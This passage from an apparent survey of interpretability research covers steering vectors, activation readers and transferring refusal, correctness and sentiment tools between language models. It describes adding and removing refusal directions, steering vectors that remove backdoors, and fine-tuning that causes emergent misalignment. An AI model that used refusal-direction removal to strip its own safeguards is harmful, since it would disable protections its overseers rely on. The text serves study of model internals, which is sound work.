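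The tested strengths are far apart, so the eightfold range is approximate. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmless prompts at 0.8 but fewer than half at 0.4, so the strength it needed was between the two. Gemma-2-27B refused 50% at 0.1. The two models therefore differ at least fourfold, even though the scale already allows for the size of their activations. Finding the strength doesn't take much compute. With 64 test prompts and five strengths, a researcher generates 320 answers per model for each layer they try.

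Layers were easier to choose in this study. A library could use the layer halfway up the model as its default for refusal, which would be right most of the time. It would need different defaults for other tools, since Armstrong and colleagues read sentiment and correctness three quarters of the way up in every model.

No such rule emerged when Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered seven models to answer in a different language. The models came from four families and had about 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav recorded activations for thousands of sentences and their translations, found the directions along which the activations varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. If d is that direction, with length 1, and Δ is the average distance between the languages along it, steering replaces an activation h with

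h′ = h + αΔd.

At α = 1, the activation moves by the average gap between the languages.

Srivastav found that the best layer for steering depended on the target language, even within one model and along one axis. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and was noticeably less effective around layer 12, the layer a "halfway up" rule would give. Steering from Chinese to English worked across a much wider range of layers, with no such dip. At layer 18 with α = 2, it reduced the share of Chinese characters in the answers from 89% to 0.3%.

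These results depend on the direction of the added vector, not just on the disturbance from adding one. At layer 18 with α = 5, the language direction produced answers with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. But the best layers varied with the model's family and size and with the pair of languages, and strong steering at late layers often made the model repeat itself. To find this out, Srivastav tested layers throughout the network in most of the models, generating about 1.32 million texts in all. The largest model would have required too much computation, so Srivastav tested only some of its layers. A user with one model and one pair of languages would still have to search for a good layer, but the search could be far smaller.

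### A shared decoder for activation readers

Activation readers take more work to fit to each model than steering vectors do, because someone has to train a language model on each target model's activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a way to reuse most of that language model. The Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV) has a decoder, the language model that writes the answers, and a separate adapter for each donor, the model whose activations are read. Each adapter is a neural network with about 241 million parameters, unlike the adapters in TransformerLens, which programmers write by hand.

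In the standard set-up, the decoder is Qwen3-4B, and it reads an activation from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's activation has 4,096 numbers, and Qwen's input for each token has 2,560. The adapter turns the single activation into 64 lists of 2,560 numbers, called soft tokens. These take the place of words at the start of the decoder's prompt but needn't correspond to any word. The question follows them, and the decoder never receives the original text. Training has two stages.

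1. *Recovering the text.* The researchers freeze the decoder and train only the adapter, so that the decoder can write out the text that led to the activation. They used about 469,000 texts of up to 64 tokens.
2. *Answering questions.* They train the adapter further, together with a LoRA on the decoder, on about 951,000 questions and answers about the texts. Another language model wrote these. Some concern details ("What was this person's profession?") and others the general topic.

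Both stages minimise the same quantity,

L = −(1/T) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | z, q, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where z stands for the soft tokens, q for the prompt and y for the correct output, which has T tokens. In the first stage y is the text, and in the second it is the answer. L falls as the decoder gives the correct next token a higher probability.

The researchers tried two ways of handling a new donor. Full training keeps the same basic decoder but repeats both stages, producing a new adapter and a new LoRA. Adapter-only transfer keeps a LoRA trained on another donor and trains only a new adapter. It tests whether a decoder that has learned to answer questions about one model's activations can do the same for another's.

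#### How well it answers

The test had 1,500 questions, and each reader received a single activation. The activation oracle (AO) and LatentQA, an earlier reader, each read activations from the model it was built from. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meanings. Higher scores are better on both.

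| Donor | Reader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen decoder, full training | 0.254 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen decoder, LoRA from Llama, new adapter only | 0.260 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-4B | AO | 0.198 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | 0.235 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UAV, Llama decoder, full training | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UAV, Qwen decoder, full training | 0.274 | 0.369 |
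| Llama 3.1 8B | UAV, Qwen decoder, LoRA from Qwen, new adapter only | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AO | 0.273 | 0.362 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LatentQA | 0.285 | 0.370 |

For Qwen, the fully trained UAV beat the oracle by 0.110 in BERTScore (95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.124). The UAV's lead over LatentQA was real but small, at 0.017. Most of the oracle's deficit came from questions about facts, where it scored 0.158 against the UAV's 0.374. On classification, the oracle was slightly ahead. Having only a single activation may have put the oracle at a disadvantage, since Bauer and colleagues found that oracles answer much better with 20 or 50 activations.

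Adapter-only transfer caused no apparent drop in scores for Qwen, where the decoder was reading activations from its own base model. For Llama, neither the decoder nor the LoRA came from Llama itself, and the scores fell below those of the oracle and LatentQA. The Llama result is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to reuse as much as possible on an unrelated model. The loss was moderate, and full training with the Qwen decoder recovered most of it. Fully trained versions with the same decoder also read activations from two Gemma 3 models and Yi-1.5-34B, which is more than eight times the decoder's size, with BERTScores between 0.354 and 0.377.

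These scores are hard to interpret on their own, so two language models also graded 50 answers for each type of question. On questions about facts, 64% to 70% of the answers were at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% were at least partly right about the details. For summaries, the figures were 8% to 16% for the topic and 4% to 6% for the details. In one case, the text was about Syria withdrawing its security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the answer was about Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. Overlap scores can give such an answer partial credit because it shares several words with the correct one.

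Some of the performance doesn't depend on the activations. With the adapter's output removed, the trained decoder still did fairly well on classification, presumably because the question alone often suggests a likely answer. It did much worse on facts and summaries, so the adapter passes on information about the particular text.

The user can type any question, but the decoder must have been trained on that kind of question to answer it well. A version trained only on classification and summaries had a BERTScore of 0.143 on facts. Further training on facts raised this to 0.366, but its score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. A version trained on all the tasks together scored 0.361 on facts and 0.314 on the original tasks. Adding a new type of question therefore means training on the old data again as well.

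#### What it costs

When a donor with 12 billion parameters was also the decoder, one pass through the training data took 7.1 GPU-hours in the first stage and 26.5 in the second. With the 4-billion-parameter decoder, these fell to 2.7 and 11.6, which reduced the total by 57%, from 33.6 to 14.3 GPU-hours. Part of the saving comes from recording the activations beforehand, so that the donor doesn't have to stay in memory. But the best loss on held-out data rose from 1.600 to 1.659. Since the loss is an average negative log probability, the typical probability of the correct token was about 6% lower.

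The saving is relative to the larger decoder in the same set-up, and training a UAV doesn't necessarily take less compute than training an ordinary oracle. A single training pass for the UAV takes more than the 10 GPU-hours Karvonen and colleagues used to train their whole oracle for Qwen3-8B. The standard procedure allows up to 16 passes in the first stage and 10 in the second, though training ends early if the model stops improving. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different data. Adapter-only transfer trains fewer parameters, but it probably saves only part of the compute because it still has to run the decoder on every example.

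#### What the answers are evidence of

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes its tool as a "readout", not a causal or mechanistic explanation. As with a probe, a correct answer from the tool does not show whether the donor model uses the information.

The evidence also covers only one kind of readout. The first stage trains the adapter to recover text, and the test questions are about what the text contained. A UAV could therefore get a perfect score through text inversion, the weakness that Jakkli and colleagues found in oracles. The test doesn't measure whether a UAV could reveal a hidden goal or an unspoken reason.

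The UAV needs a separate adapter for each layer of each donor. Adapters for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would total about 7.7 billion parameters, nearly as many as Llama itself. An activation oracle works with only one model, but a single trained oracle can read several of its layers. The UAV shares a decoder between models but is somewhat less flexible across the layers of each one, so it is better suited to reading the same layer in many models than to following a computation through all the layers of one.

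## Carrying a tool from one model to another

Each adapter in the Universal Activation Verbalizer is a large network because it has to pass on enough information from an activation to answer almost any question. A refusal vector or a linear probe is only one direction, so a single matrix may be enough to transfer it to another model. The matrix maps activations of the source model, for which the tool was built, to activations of the target model. Researchers fit it using both models' activations on the same prompts, which need no labels.

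Armstrong and colleagues cite an early example, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), which carried steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Some vectors controlled refusal, and others removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. Oozeer and colleagues fitted each map on data from the task, which left open whether a map fitted on ordinary text would also work.

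### Why a simple map might exist

A matrix can translate between separately trained models only if they organise their activations in related ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are becoming more alike. To compare two models, they list the inputs that each model represents most similarly to a given input, repeat this for every input in a set, and measure how much the two models' lists overlap. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks overlapped more with each other. Better language models also overlapped more with image models when the language models were given captions and the image models were given the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations will suit all of them, so capable models approach a shared statistical model of reality.

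Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact of model size. Measures that compare the overall shape of two activation spaces give wider models higher scores even when the models are unrelated. Deeper models also score higher when researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling how inputs were paired between the two models and counting only similarity above that baseline. Most of the convergence in overall shape disappeared, but the models still overlapped in which inputs were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that neighbour overlap is a much weaker criterion than the common representation the hypothesis predicts.

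Carrying a tool from one model to another requires a simple map between those two models, which researchers can test for directly. It doesn't require models in general to be converging. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested for such a map in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using models that had each learned a single language from separate texts. They fitted a rotation on pairs of translated sentences, then put a rotated activation from the English model into the German model as it completed a sentence about a capital city. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer.

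Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why a matrix could be enough to translate between models with the same training data and tokens. Suppose both models draw on one large set of features, z, and each stores a compressed version of it, x = zP in the source and y = zQ in the target. Then y ≈ xP⁺Q, where P⁺ is the matrix that comes closest to undoing P. The approximation may be poor, because no map can restore what the source's compression has lost. It was good enough to transfer a steering vector for dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one, which then brought dogs into an unrelated text.

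### Fitting the map and moving the tool

Armstrong and colleagues used the following procedure.

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and record each model's activation at the last token. Both models have read the whole prompt by then, so it doesn't matter that they may cut it into different tokens. Rescale every activation to length 1.
2. Put the source activations in the rows of a matrix X and the target activations in the rows of Y, and subtract the average row from each. Find the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².
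3. Send the source activations that defined the tool through the map, and rebuild the tool from the results.
4. Use the carried tool in the target, and compare it with the native tool and with random directions.

Step 2 is called ridge regression. Its first term is the error in predicting the target's activations, and its second is a penalty that stops W from fitting noise. The solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

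so fitting a map takes one calculation and no lengthy training. Between an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, W has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, or about 14.7 million. Armstrong and colleagues set λ by leaving out one prompt at a time and checking how well the map predicted the missing activation.

For a mean difference δ, step 3 amounts to multiplying δ by W, apart from some rescaling. The averages subtracted in step 2 cancel because δ is a difference.

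A probe that isn't a mean difference must be carried differently from a steering direction, as Sadeghi and Becker explain. A steering direction is a displacement, so the source-to-target map can be applied to it as to any activation. A probe w scores source activations x, but the target has only its own activations y. This requires a second map R, fitted from target to source so that x ≈ yR plus a constant. The probe's score on x is then, up to a constant, the score of wRᵀ on y, so wRᵀ is the carried probe.

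The two rules can give quite different results. Suppose the target stores the same two numbers as the source, but with the first ten times as large. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), because a push in the target has to be ten times larger along the first axis. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), because it has to give the first number a tenth of the weight. The rules agree if the map is a rotation. Armstrong and colleagues could carry all their tools forward because each one, including the two they used for reading, was a mean difference or an average of mean differences.

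### Three tools and 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues carried three tools between 11 chat models. The models have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and form 110 ordered pairs of source and target.

- The *refusal direction* is the usual mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions. To test it, they added it to the target's activations and counted how many of 64 harmless requests the target then refused.
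- The *correctness direction* comes from 50 labelled questions, and scores each possible answer to a new one. They tested it on science questions from ARC and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.
- The *sentiment probe* separates positive from negative reviews.

They measured success by recovery, the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀).

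E is the refusal rate or accuracy with each tool, and E₀ is the rate without one. If a target refuses 2% of harmless requests without a tool, 92% with its own direction and 47% with a carried one, recovery is (47 − 2)/(92 − 2), or 50%. Recovery means little if the native tool hardly works, so Armstrong and colleagues left out Mistral-7B as a target for refusal and two small models as targets for ARC. For sentiment, they report accuracy instead of recovery, and the native probes averaged 89.5%.

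They fitted maps on several sets of prompts. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including maths, law and medicine. A second map also used unlabelled *task prompts*, of the kind the tool works on. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions; for correctness, possible answers to 200 questions from each dataset; and for sentiment, 256 reviews.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
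|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| General, plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General, carrying a random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

With the general map, the refusal direction had about half its native effect on average, ranging from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma-2-2B. Adding task prompts to the map raised the average to 102%, and no target fell below 97%. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to programming while steering it with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The direction didn't change the answer when they used the general map, but with task prompts added, Llama refused in the same words as when they steered it with its own direction.

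The 102% applies only at each target's lowest working strength, so it doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Over the full range of strengths, the two are practically equal. Carried directions recovered 95%, and native directions scored 96% on the same measure when Armstrong and colleagues computed them from rescaled activations, as the map requires.

The random controls recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so neither the map nor the size of the push explains the result. This check matters because other groups have found mapped directions that changed behaviour no more than random ones. In a separate test, removing a carried refusal direction from the target model's activations also reproduced much of the effect of removing the model's own.

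The recoveries for ARC can be large negative numbers because the baseline E₀ is the model's ordinary accuracy, which is far above chance. Suppose a model normally gets 60% right and its own correctness direction raises this to 80%. A useless direction that amounts to guessing among four answers gets 25%, so its recovery is (25 − 60)/(80 − 60), or −175%. A recovery of 16% is therefore much better than that of a useless direction, although its 95% interval runs from −23% to 46%. The intervals are wide because the pairs share only 11 models.

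#### How many task prompts it takes

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough. Armstrong and colleagues drew a random set of these prompts five times for each of the 100 usable pairs. Average recovery was again 102%, and 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The worst recovered 44%. Most of the weak runs had Llama-3.2-1B as their target. That model's native direction has a small effect, so any shortfall is a larger percentage of it.

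The correctness direction needed more prompts. On ARC, recovery rose from 16% to 43% with answers added to 10 questions, to 77% with 50, and to 88% with 200. The general prompts already included 600 ARC questions, but these helped little because they had no answers, and the correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer.

When the map included task prompts, model family and size hardly mattered for refusal. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse recovered 96%. The exception was ARC, where the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. The TruthfulQA and sentiment tools also transferred between chat models and four base models, which have not had chat training, recovering 93% to 101%.

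### Building the tool in the target instead

Anyone who can run the target model on task prompts could also use those prompts to build a tool in that model. Armstrong and colleagues compared carrying a tool over from another model with building one in the target, either with or without labels. The tool built without labels was the direction along which the target's activations on the prompts varied most. The sentiment figures are differences in accuracy from the native probe, in percentage points.

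| Tool and number of prompts | Carried | Built without labels | Built with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

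Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another saves no labelling, because the only labels a mean difference needs are supplied by choosing 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. The transfer is still evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways, since a direction computed from one model's activations is unlikely to steer ten others by accident.

For correctness and sentiment, carrying a tool over replaces some labels, but not many. The direction of greatest variation in the target was useless for ARC and poor for sentiment, while the carried tools came close to the native ones. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the carried ARC direction is worth about 25 labelled questions in the target. For sentiment, the carried probe beat one trained on labels by 9 points with 10 reviews, but the two were level by 50.

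Even this saving applies only if the source's labelled examples are no longer available. The labels for these three tools describe the texts, not the model, so someone who still has the 50 questions that defined the source's correctness direction can run the target on them and fit a native tool. Carrying a tool over makes more sense if the examples are lost or private, or if fitting the tool took a lot of compute.

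### Coverage

The difference between 54% and 102% comes mostly from the penalty λ in ridge regression, which shrinks the map only slightly where the training activations vary a lot, and towards zero where they hardly vary. Along each principal axis of the training data, the map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of a vector's component, where s is the sum of the squared distances of the training activations from their average along that axis. The map keeps 99% when s is 99 times λ, but only 10% when s is a ninth of λ.

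To find the effect on the tool, suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, plus noise:

y = xA + b + ε.

Substituting this into the formula for W gives, on average over the noise, W = SA, where

S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

The native tool is then δA on average, and the carried tool is δSA. Since I − S = λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, the difference between them is

δSA − δA = −λδ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹A.

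S does all the damage here, by shrinking parts of δ before A can translate them. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the share of the tool's length that survives:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖.

It lies between 0 and 1. Computing it takes the source's activations, the tool and λ, and no labels from the target.

Their Proposition 1 turns coverage into a guarantee. It assumes that the linear relation holds, with the same A and b, on the prompts used to fit the map and on those that define the tool, and that the noise averages zero and is independent of x. Then the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native tool satisfies

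sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖.

The proof starts from the fact that, along each axis, the map keeps s/(s + λ) of the tool and loses λ/(s + λ). The squares of these fractions add to at most 1, so the lost part δ(I − S) is no longer than ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Multiplying by A stretches the lost part by a factor of at most ‖A‖, so the error in the carried tool is at most ‖A‖‖δ‖√(1 − c²). The sine of the angle between two vectors is at most the length of their difference divided by the length of either one, so dividing this limit on the error by the native tool's length, ‖δA‖, gives the bound.

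The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large if A shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions, which would happen if the target model barely represented the concept. When κ√(1 − c²) is 1 or more, the bound is uninformative because no sine exceeds 1. The proposition also omits the real procedure's rescaling of mapped activations.

#### A worked case

Suppose two models have identical activations, each made up of two numbers, so that A is the identity matrix and κ = 1. Let λ = 1 and let the tool be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The prompts used to fit the map have strength 100 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second.

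The map keeps 100/101 = 0.99 of the tool's first number but only 0.1/1.1 = 0.09 of its second, so the carried tool is (0.594, 0.073). Even though the two models are the same, the carried tool's length, and so its coverage, is only 0.60, and it points about 46 degrees away from the native tool.

Adding ten prompts, five of them one unit above the average on the second axis and five one unit below, raises the second strength to 10.1. The map then keeps 10.1/11.1 = 0.91 of the tool's second number. The carried tool becomes (0.594, 0.728), with a coverage of 0.94, and is only about 2 degrees off. Doubling the original data instead would have raised the second strength only to 0.2, leaving the tool about 41 degrees off.

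The bound allows 53 degrees in the first case and 20 in the second, so it can be very loose. Low coverage doesn't always ruin a tool. If both strengths were 1, the map would halve both numbers and coverage would be 0.5, but the tool would still point in exactly the right direction.

#### How well coverage predicts recovery

The school maths map, which carried almost none of the refusal direction, had coverage of 0.46. The general map had 0.88, and task prompts raised this to 0.995. Over more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and both correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, coverage worked almost like a threshold. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

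The threshold doesn't carry over to other tools. TruthfulQA recovered 77% at an average coverage of 0.64, while refusal recovered only 54% at 0.88. Coverage also can't be used to choose a source. Among refusal pairs with the general map, the correlation between coverage and recovery was −0.05, presumably because pairs differ in κ and in how linear their relation is. Coverage is therefore best for deciding whether a map needs more prompts of the right kind.

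Armstrong and colleagues found another measure that helps choose a source. They put mapped activations into the target on held-out general prompts and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. With the general map, picking the source whose activations changed these predictions least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. The best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), by three of the same researchers, reported that maps fitted on one domain failed on another in all 20 pairs of models tested. In the new study, maps fitted on a single domain explained 48% of the variance in activations on new prompts from that domain, but on other domains they usually did worse than guessing the average activation. One map fitted on all nine domains explained 47%. Leaving a domain out of the fitting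 data brought the failure back, so the maps had failed to extrapolate to prompts unlike those used to fit them.

The linearity assumption held fairly well. A curved map explained only about 5 percentage points more of the variance than a linear one, and maps fitted to small neighbourhoods of similar prompts did no better than a global one. These checks used general prompts, so they don't establish that the relation is linear for every tool.

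Armstrong and colleagues tested only linear tools, and only on open models, since fitting a map requires the target model's activations. They did not test SAE features or circuits, which may need a different kind of map. They never steered with the correctness or sentiment tools, and they detected refusals by looking for stock phrases. Users also have to know which prompts a tool works on, which is easy for refusal but harder for something like a hidden goal.

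### Carrying tools that are expensive to fit

SAEs and activation readers take far more compute to train than a mean difference, so carrying one to another model could save much more compute. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried SAEs between models of the same family. They trained one map from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's, and another in the opposite direction. An activation from the larger model passes through the first map, the smaller model's SAE, and then the second map. Both maps are linear apart from a constant, so multiplying them into the SAE's matrices gives an ordinary SAE for the larger model.

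The carried SAEs were better than random but clearly worse than native ones. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that a carried SAE can only detect and write features in the part of the larger model's activation space that the smaller model's activations reach. The carried SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. In two small Pythia models, training from it reached high levels of explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch, even including the compute for the maps.

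Researchers can train one SAE for several models at once instead of carrying it from one to another. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of about a billion parameters from different families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. In half of the training steps, the choice of which features to activate for a piece of text depends on all the models together. In the other half, it depends on a single randomly chosen model, so that the SAE also works when only one model is running. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Researchers can add a new model by training only an encoder and decoder for it, and can then reuse the existing feature descriptions.

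A shared space also reduces the number of maps. Eleven models need 110 maps if each pair has its own in each direction, but only 11 pairs of adapters if every model connects to a common space. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) built such a space from four models, then attached a fifth, OLMo, without changing the rest. A single set of probes for nine concepts, trained on the four original models, had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo, though only 0.853 for bias on OLMo.

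However, Kim and colleagues first screened out incompatible models. They fitted a ridge map from each candidate to a Llama model and tested whether they could use a mapped activation to pick out the matching text from 4,096 options. This worked at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% for those they rejected, so the two groups were easy to separate. The good results therefore apply to compatible models, but the screening needs no labels.

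Sometimes a user can keep a compute-intensive tool on the source model and transfer only its output. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and used it to make a steering direction that discourages the model from rechecking its work. Where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the NLA's description to predict that the solution would continue instead. Vitenko then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and averaged the differences between them. Ridge maps transferred the resulting direction to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters.

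On 400 maths questions, the carried direction shortened the larger models' output by 30% to 35%, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the carried direction shortened output by 31.9%, compared with 26.7% for a mean-difference direction built in that model. The two directions were made in different ways, so this doesn't show that carrying a direction improves it. Vitenko also had to tune the strength for each target, and on competition problems the direction reduced accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size, including the source.

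The NLA did not carry over nearly as well. On its own model, it explained 63% of the variance in new activations. This fell to 33% when Vitenko mapped activations from the 8-billion-parameter model down to the NLA and mapped its reconstructions back up. The maps alone kept 58%, so most of the loss came from turning the mapped activations into words and back. The descriptions were mainly about the text that both models had read, and contained little about what the larger model would do next. With these maps, an NLA trained on a small model was more useful for making a direction to carry over than for reading the larger model.

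## When a reused tool fails

Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction between 100 pairs of models with almost no loss, but other researchers have tried similar transfers and had much worse results. Sometimes the problem is the map between the two models. In other cases no map could have helped, because the tool also fails on a fine-tuned copy of its own model, or on the same model in a new setting. These problems need different remedies. For example, using more prompts to build the map doesn't help if the steering is applied at the wrong layer.

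### Random directions that work equally well

A failed transfer can look like a success. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small chat models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave on requests unrelated to code. Syed tracked one symptom by counting how many answers to 115 non-coding prompts contained code. Each original model gave 4 such answers, and the fine-tuned versions gave between 43 and 76.

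For each model, Syed subtracted the original version's average last-layer activation from the fine-tuned version's, using the same prompts for both. Syed then steered each fine-tuned model against either its own mean difference or one mapped from another model by ridge regression.

| Fine-tuned model | Fall in answers with code, own direction | Fall with the best carried direction |
|---|---|---|
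| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38 | 43 (from Gemma) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | 46 (from Qwen) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 38 | 25 (from Qwen) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | None worked |

Gemma's direction recovered 113% (43/38) of the effect of Qwen's own direction, but random directions of the same length did about as well. Syed called a direction specific only if every control had less than half its effect. Qwen's, Llama's and Ministral's own directions passed this test, while Gemma's passed with some random seeds and failed with another. Six of the 12 directions carried between models had a substantial effect, but all six failed the test against a random direction, a direction at right angles to the carried one, or both.

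Syed suggests that the target's activation space may be sensitive to any push near the axis of misalignment. Vector length is another possible explanation. In Syed's tests on Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random vectors as long as the native directions changed the count by at most 2, while random vectors as long as the carried directions had large effects. The simplest explanation for this difference is that the carried directions were longer. A ridge map doesn't preserve length, and a long enough push in any direction will disturb a model.

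The behaviour being tested matters too, because many kinds of disturbance might stop a model from adding unwanted code but few would make it start. Adding the native direction to the original models raised Qwen's count from 4 to 14 and left the other three at 4. Armstrong and colleagues mainly tested whether a carried direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, which random directions hardly ever did.

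Coverage, the share of a tool that the map preserves, could explain only part of this conflict. Syed fitted the maps on 115 prompts, but the direction separates two versions of a model, not two kinds of prompt. If the maps preserved little of that direction, the mapped version may have been little better than a random vector. But low coverage on its own makes a mapped tool weaker, so it doesn't explain why random vectors were so effective.

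### When there is little effect to recover

According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) found that steering directions carried over from another model worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Yet Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect. The difference could be due to their maps, which included prompts of the kind the tool works on. But small models' own directions may also be weaker. The 1-billion-parameter Llama's own correctness direction lowered its accuracy on the ARC science questions from 37% to 34%, so there was no benefit for a carried direction to recover.

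Researchers who reuse probes across languages have the same problem. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) compares 17 languages and finds that a probe for one language works less well on another when their grammars are further apart (r = −0.66). However, the probes for four of the languages scored at or below chance even on their own language. Languages that were further from the others on average also tended to have probes that did worse on their own language (r = −0.74). Some of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore come from probes that did not work on their own language either.

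### Probes usually travel better than steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using the separate rule each type of tool requires. Testing both concepts on all six ordered pairs of models gave 12 comparisons. They measured steering at equal side effects. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, while the transferred mean-difference directions had 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the steering direction kept a smaller share than the probe.

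Measuring the share of above-chance AUROC kept slightly favours the probes. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and a carried probe keeps 85% of the above-chance part, which gives it an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.90. Converted to d′, the distance between the two groups' average scores in units of their spread, these figures are about 2.66 and 1.81, so the carried probe keeps only 68% of the separation. On this scale, Sadeghi and Becker's carried probes kept 65% to 79%, and still did better than carried steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

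Before running the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count at least 80% as strong sharing between models and less than 50% as weak. By those rules, nine comparisons were inconclusive, one showed sharing for the probe only, and two showed it for both the probe and steering. The evidence supports a tendency better than a general law, though the tendency appeared again with a third concept, whether the model would be unable to answer a question. On that concept, carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance, and carried steering had 30% to 79% of the native effect.

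In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) report a similar problem. Their preliminary attempts to intervene by writing mapped activations back into a running model failed the criteria they had set, so they restricted their main study to probes.

Steering may have lost some of its effect because the maps were fitted on too narrow a range of text. Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% in texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction also lost about half its effect until they added task prompts. It is less clear that the narrow range of text explains why probes lose less than steering directions, because both used maps fitted to the same sentences. Refitting the maps with some unlabelled reviews and trivia answers would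 show how much of the difference remains. Armstrong and colleagues' results can't settle this, because they never steered with their correctness or sentiment tools.

### Maps that fit better but transfer worse

One might expect a map that predicts the target's activations more accurately to carry tools better. Alpman and Altun found the opposite in 30 ordered pairs of models from four families. They compared ridge regression and several more flexible maps with an orthogonal Procrustes map, which may only rotate the activations. In the simplest case, where both models have the same number of dimensions, it is the matrix R that minimises

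‖Y − XR‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

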